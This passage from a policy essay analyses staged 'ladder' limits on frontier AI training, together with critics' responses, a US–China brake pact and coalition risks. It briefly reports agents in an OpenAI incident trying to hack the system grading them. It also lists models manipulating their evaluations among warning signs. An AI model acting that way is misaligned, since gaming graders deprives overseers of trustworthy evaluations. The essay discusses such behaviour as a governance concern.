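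The model's weakest assumption is that speed stays constant, because the side ahead might increase its lead once AI does most AI research. A coalition that refused to use its best AI models for research, as the waiting period requires, would lose some of that advantage to a holdout that used its own immediately. No one knows how to limit a laboratory to half speed, either. Leicht notes that the industry has not agreed whether to define pace by model capabilities, the allocation of computing power, or how resources are split between serving customers and developing new systems.

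### Critics who want more, and less

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small and mentions international coordination only occasionally. Lifland does not believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If they need many years, no American lead is long enough, and a slowdown among democracies cannot be the whole solution.

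Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This is close to the fourth and fifth rows of the table above. The plan's weakness is that the opening pause uses up part of the lead that a slow resumption depends on, so the negotiators would have to recognise failure within months.

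In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also wants more than Amodei proposes. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages these rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standard is still far too low to justify this. But Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and supports Amodei's call for three bills on technology controls, including the Chip Security Act.

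Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who would be in charge. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they became inconvenient. The essay compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without such backing might earn a fraction of what the company's engineers do, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

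The November essay, published more than two months after Karpf's article, answers part of this objection by proposing compulsory embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous training and releases. The question of the evaluators' pay remains, and a ladder would have the same problem at every step, because its safety findings are only as independent as the people who make them.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks rejected a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", along with any approval process that would replace product liability. Companies that have to pay for the damage their products cause already have a reason to be careful. Constantin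 notes that Europe has also chosen liability, with strict rules that cover software from 9 December 2026.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period supports Sacks's point about unilateral action, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Leicht warns that a single major developer outside the consensus could leave the world with almost as much risk as before. Liability also works poorly for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a court can act only if it survives the catastrophe. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well as liability.

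### Shared brakes and phased entry

Wagman's pact, under which both countries would brake when agreed warning signs appeared, would involve China from the beginning. Wagman suggests five signs:

- AI systems rapidly take over more AI research.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
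- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- New development practices make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Under a ladder, developers wait until evidence allows them to continue, whereas Wagman's pact lets them continue until evidence requires them to stop. The pact is easier to accept because developers would not have to stop on the day the parties sign it, provided that no warning sign has appeared by then. But two of the five signs may already be present. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer, and the agents in OpenAI's July incident tried to hack the system that graded them. If so, the negotiators would have to set thresholds above today's level or have developers stop immediately.

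Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and that embedded evaluators cannot tell Washington or Beijing what the other is doing. The pact would rely on deterrence, which may fail if one side expects an enormous gain from cheating, as it may under a hold. The five signs would still be useful in a ladder as reasons to lower the limit before anything goes badly wrong.

MIRI's draft also has phases, from early trials of verification to the 120-day deadline for declaring chip clusters, but they establish a hold and include no steps for raising the training limits again.

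The two kinds of staging could be combined, since the chip register and inspection trials that prepare for a hold would also supply the coverage and verification figures needed to lift it in stages. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a similar start, asking the US government to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures before any deal. If the talks failed, this work would still help a smaller coalition check its own members.

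### Would anyone still join?

If member states resume scaling while another state stays outside the agreement, that state loses one reason to sign, since it can buy or copy the members' models and remain free to scale as it likes. Resuming in stages could therefore leave some states outside permanently.

Members can put pressure on states that stay outside. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. The threat works only if China believes that signing would end the restrictions. If American officials want the controls to continue whatever China does, as Amodei's call to maintain them suggests, China has little reason to sign.

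A ladder does offer something to a country in second place, because its limits apply equally to every member. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips for one run at the limit could train a model as large as any American company's, so the gap between their best models should shrink over time. But equal limits make the ladder less attractive to the United States, which would give up much of the benefit of having seven times as many chips. American negotiators might accept equal limits on training if their companies could still run many more copies of the resulting models.

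The coverage requirements also give existing members a reason to recruit. A coalition at 83 percent cannot take the third step in the example, so a group of states with another 2 percent could ask for chips, money or a share of the decisions in return for joining, and some would want more. In June 2026, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued that the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should rest with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, working with the United Nations. States that did not help write the rules may find such a body easier to join, though the US government is less likely to accept it.

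### Danger inside the coalition

A coalition with 85 percent of the world's computing capacity is also where someone is most likely to build a system that nobody can control. High coverage would not prevent this, and might make it more likely if officials mistook growing membership for progress on safety. Each step of the ladder therefore has to require all the conditions, so that extra coverage can never make up for a weak safety case.

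Small steps reduce the danger from any single mistake, but the risk accumulates with each step. If each approval carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 8 percent over four steps and more than 11 percent over the six steps needed at three-month intervals. The later steps are probably riskier than the early ones because they allow more capable models. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years of work, the final steps should not be approved for a long time, even if every state joins the agreement.

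Members that refuse to take a step because it is too dangerous may find that harder to accept if an outsider takes it. They could tighten chip controls or negotiate, but at some point they would have to decide whether an outsider's dangerous system justifies building their own. It does only if the members' system would be substantially safer or could protect them from the outsider's, and neither is true of a system that nobody knows how to align.

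### When every step gets approved

Over time, reviews may become a formality. Companies order chips and plan data centres long before they can use them, so by the time of a review, billions of dollars may depend on approval. Growing overhang adds to the pressure, since a delay of more than about six months leaves the members further behind what their chips could do. A series of successful steps would also make reviewers more confident, even though a model at the third step may fail in ways that models at the first could not.

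The members could reduce the pressure by using expiring permissions like those described earlier, so that the limit would fall if they made no decision. They could announce the tests for the next step before developers began training for it, which would make the tests harder to relax after a failure. They could also cap chip production, or limit each declared facility to the capacity that the current step allows, so that companies would have less money at stake in the next step.

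Each of these measures gives the outsiders more time to catch up. If a coalition with a six-month lead moves at half speed while a holdout moves at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months. That is enough for five steps at three-month intervals if the coalition takes the first immediately. A single six-month refusal would use half that time. Reviewers who know this will find it very difficult to refuse, unless chip controls have slowed the holdout or it has joined.
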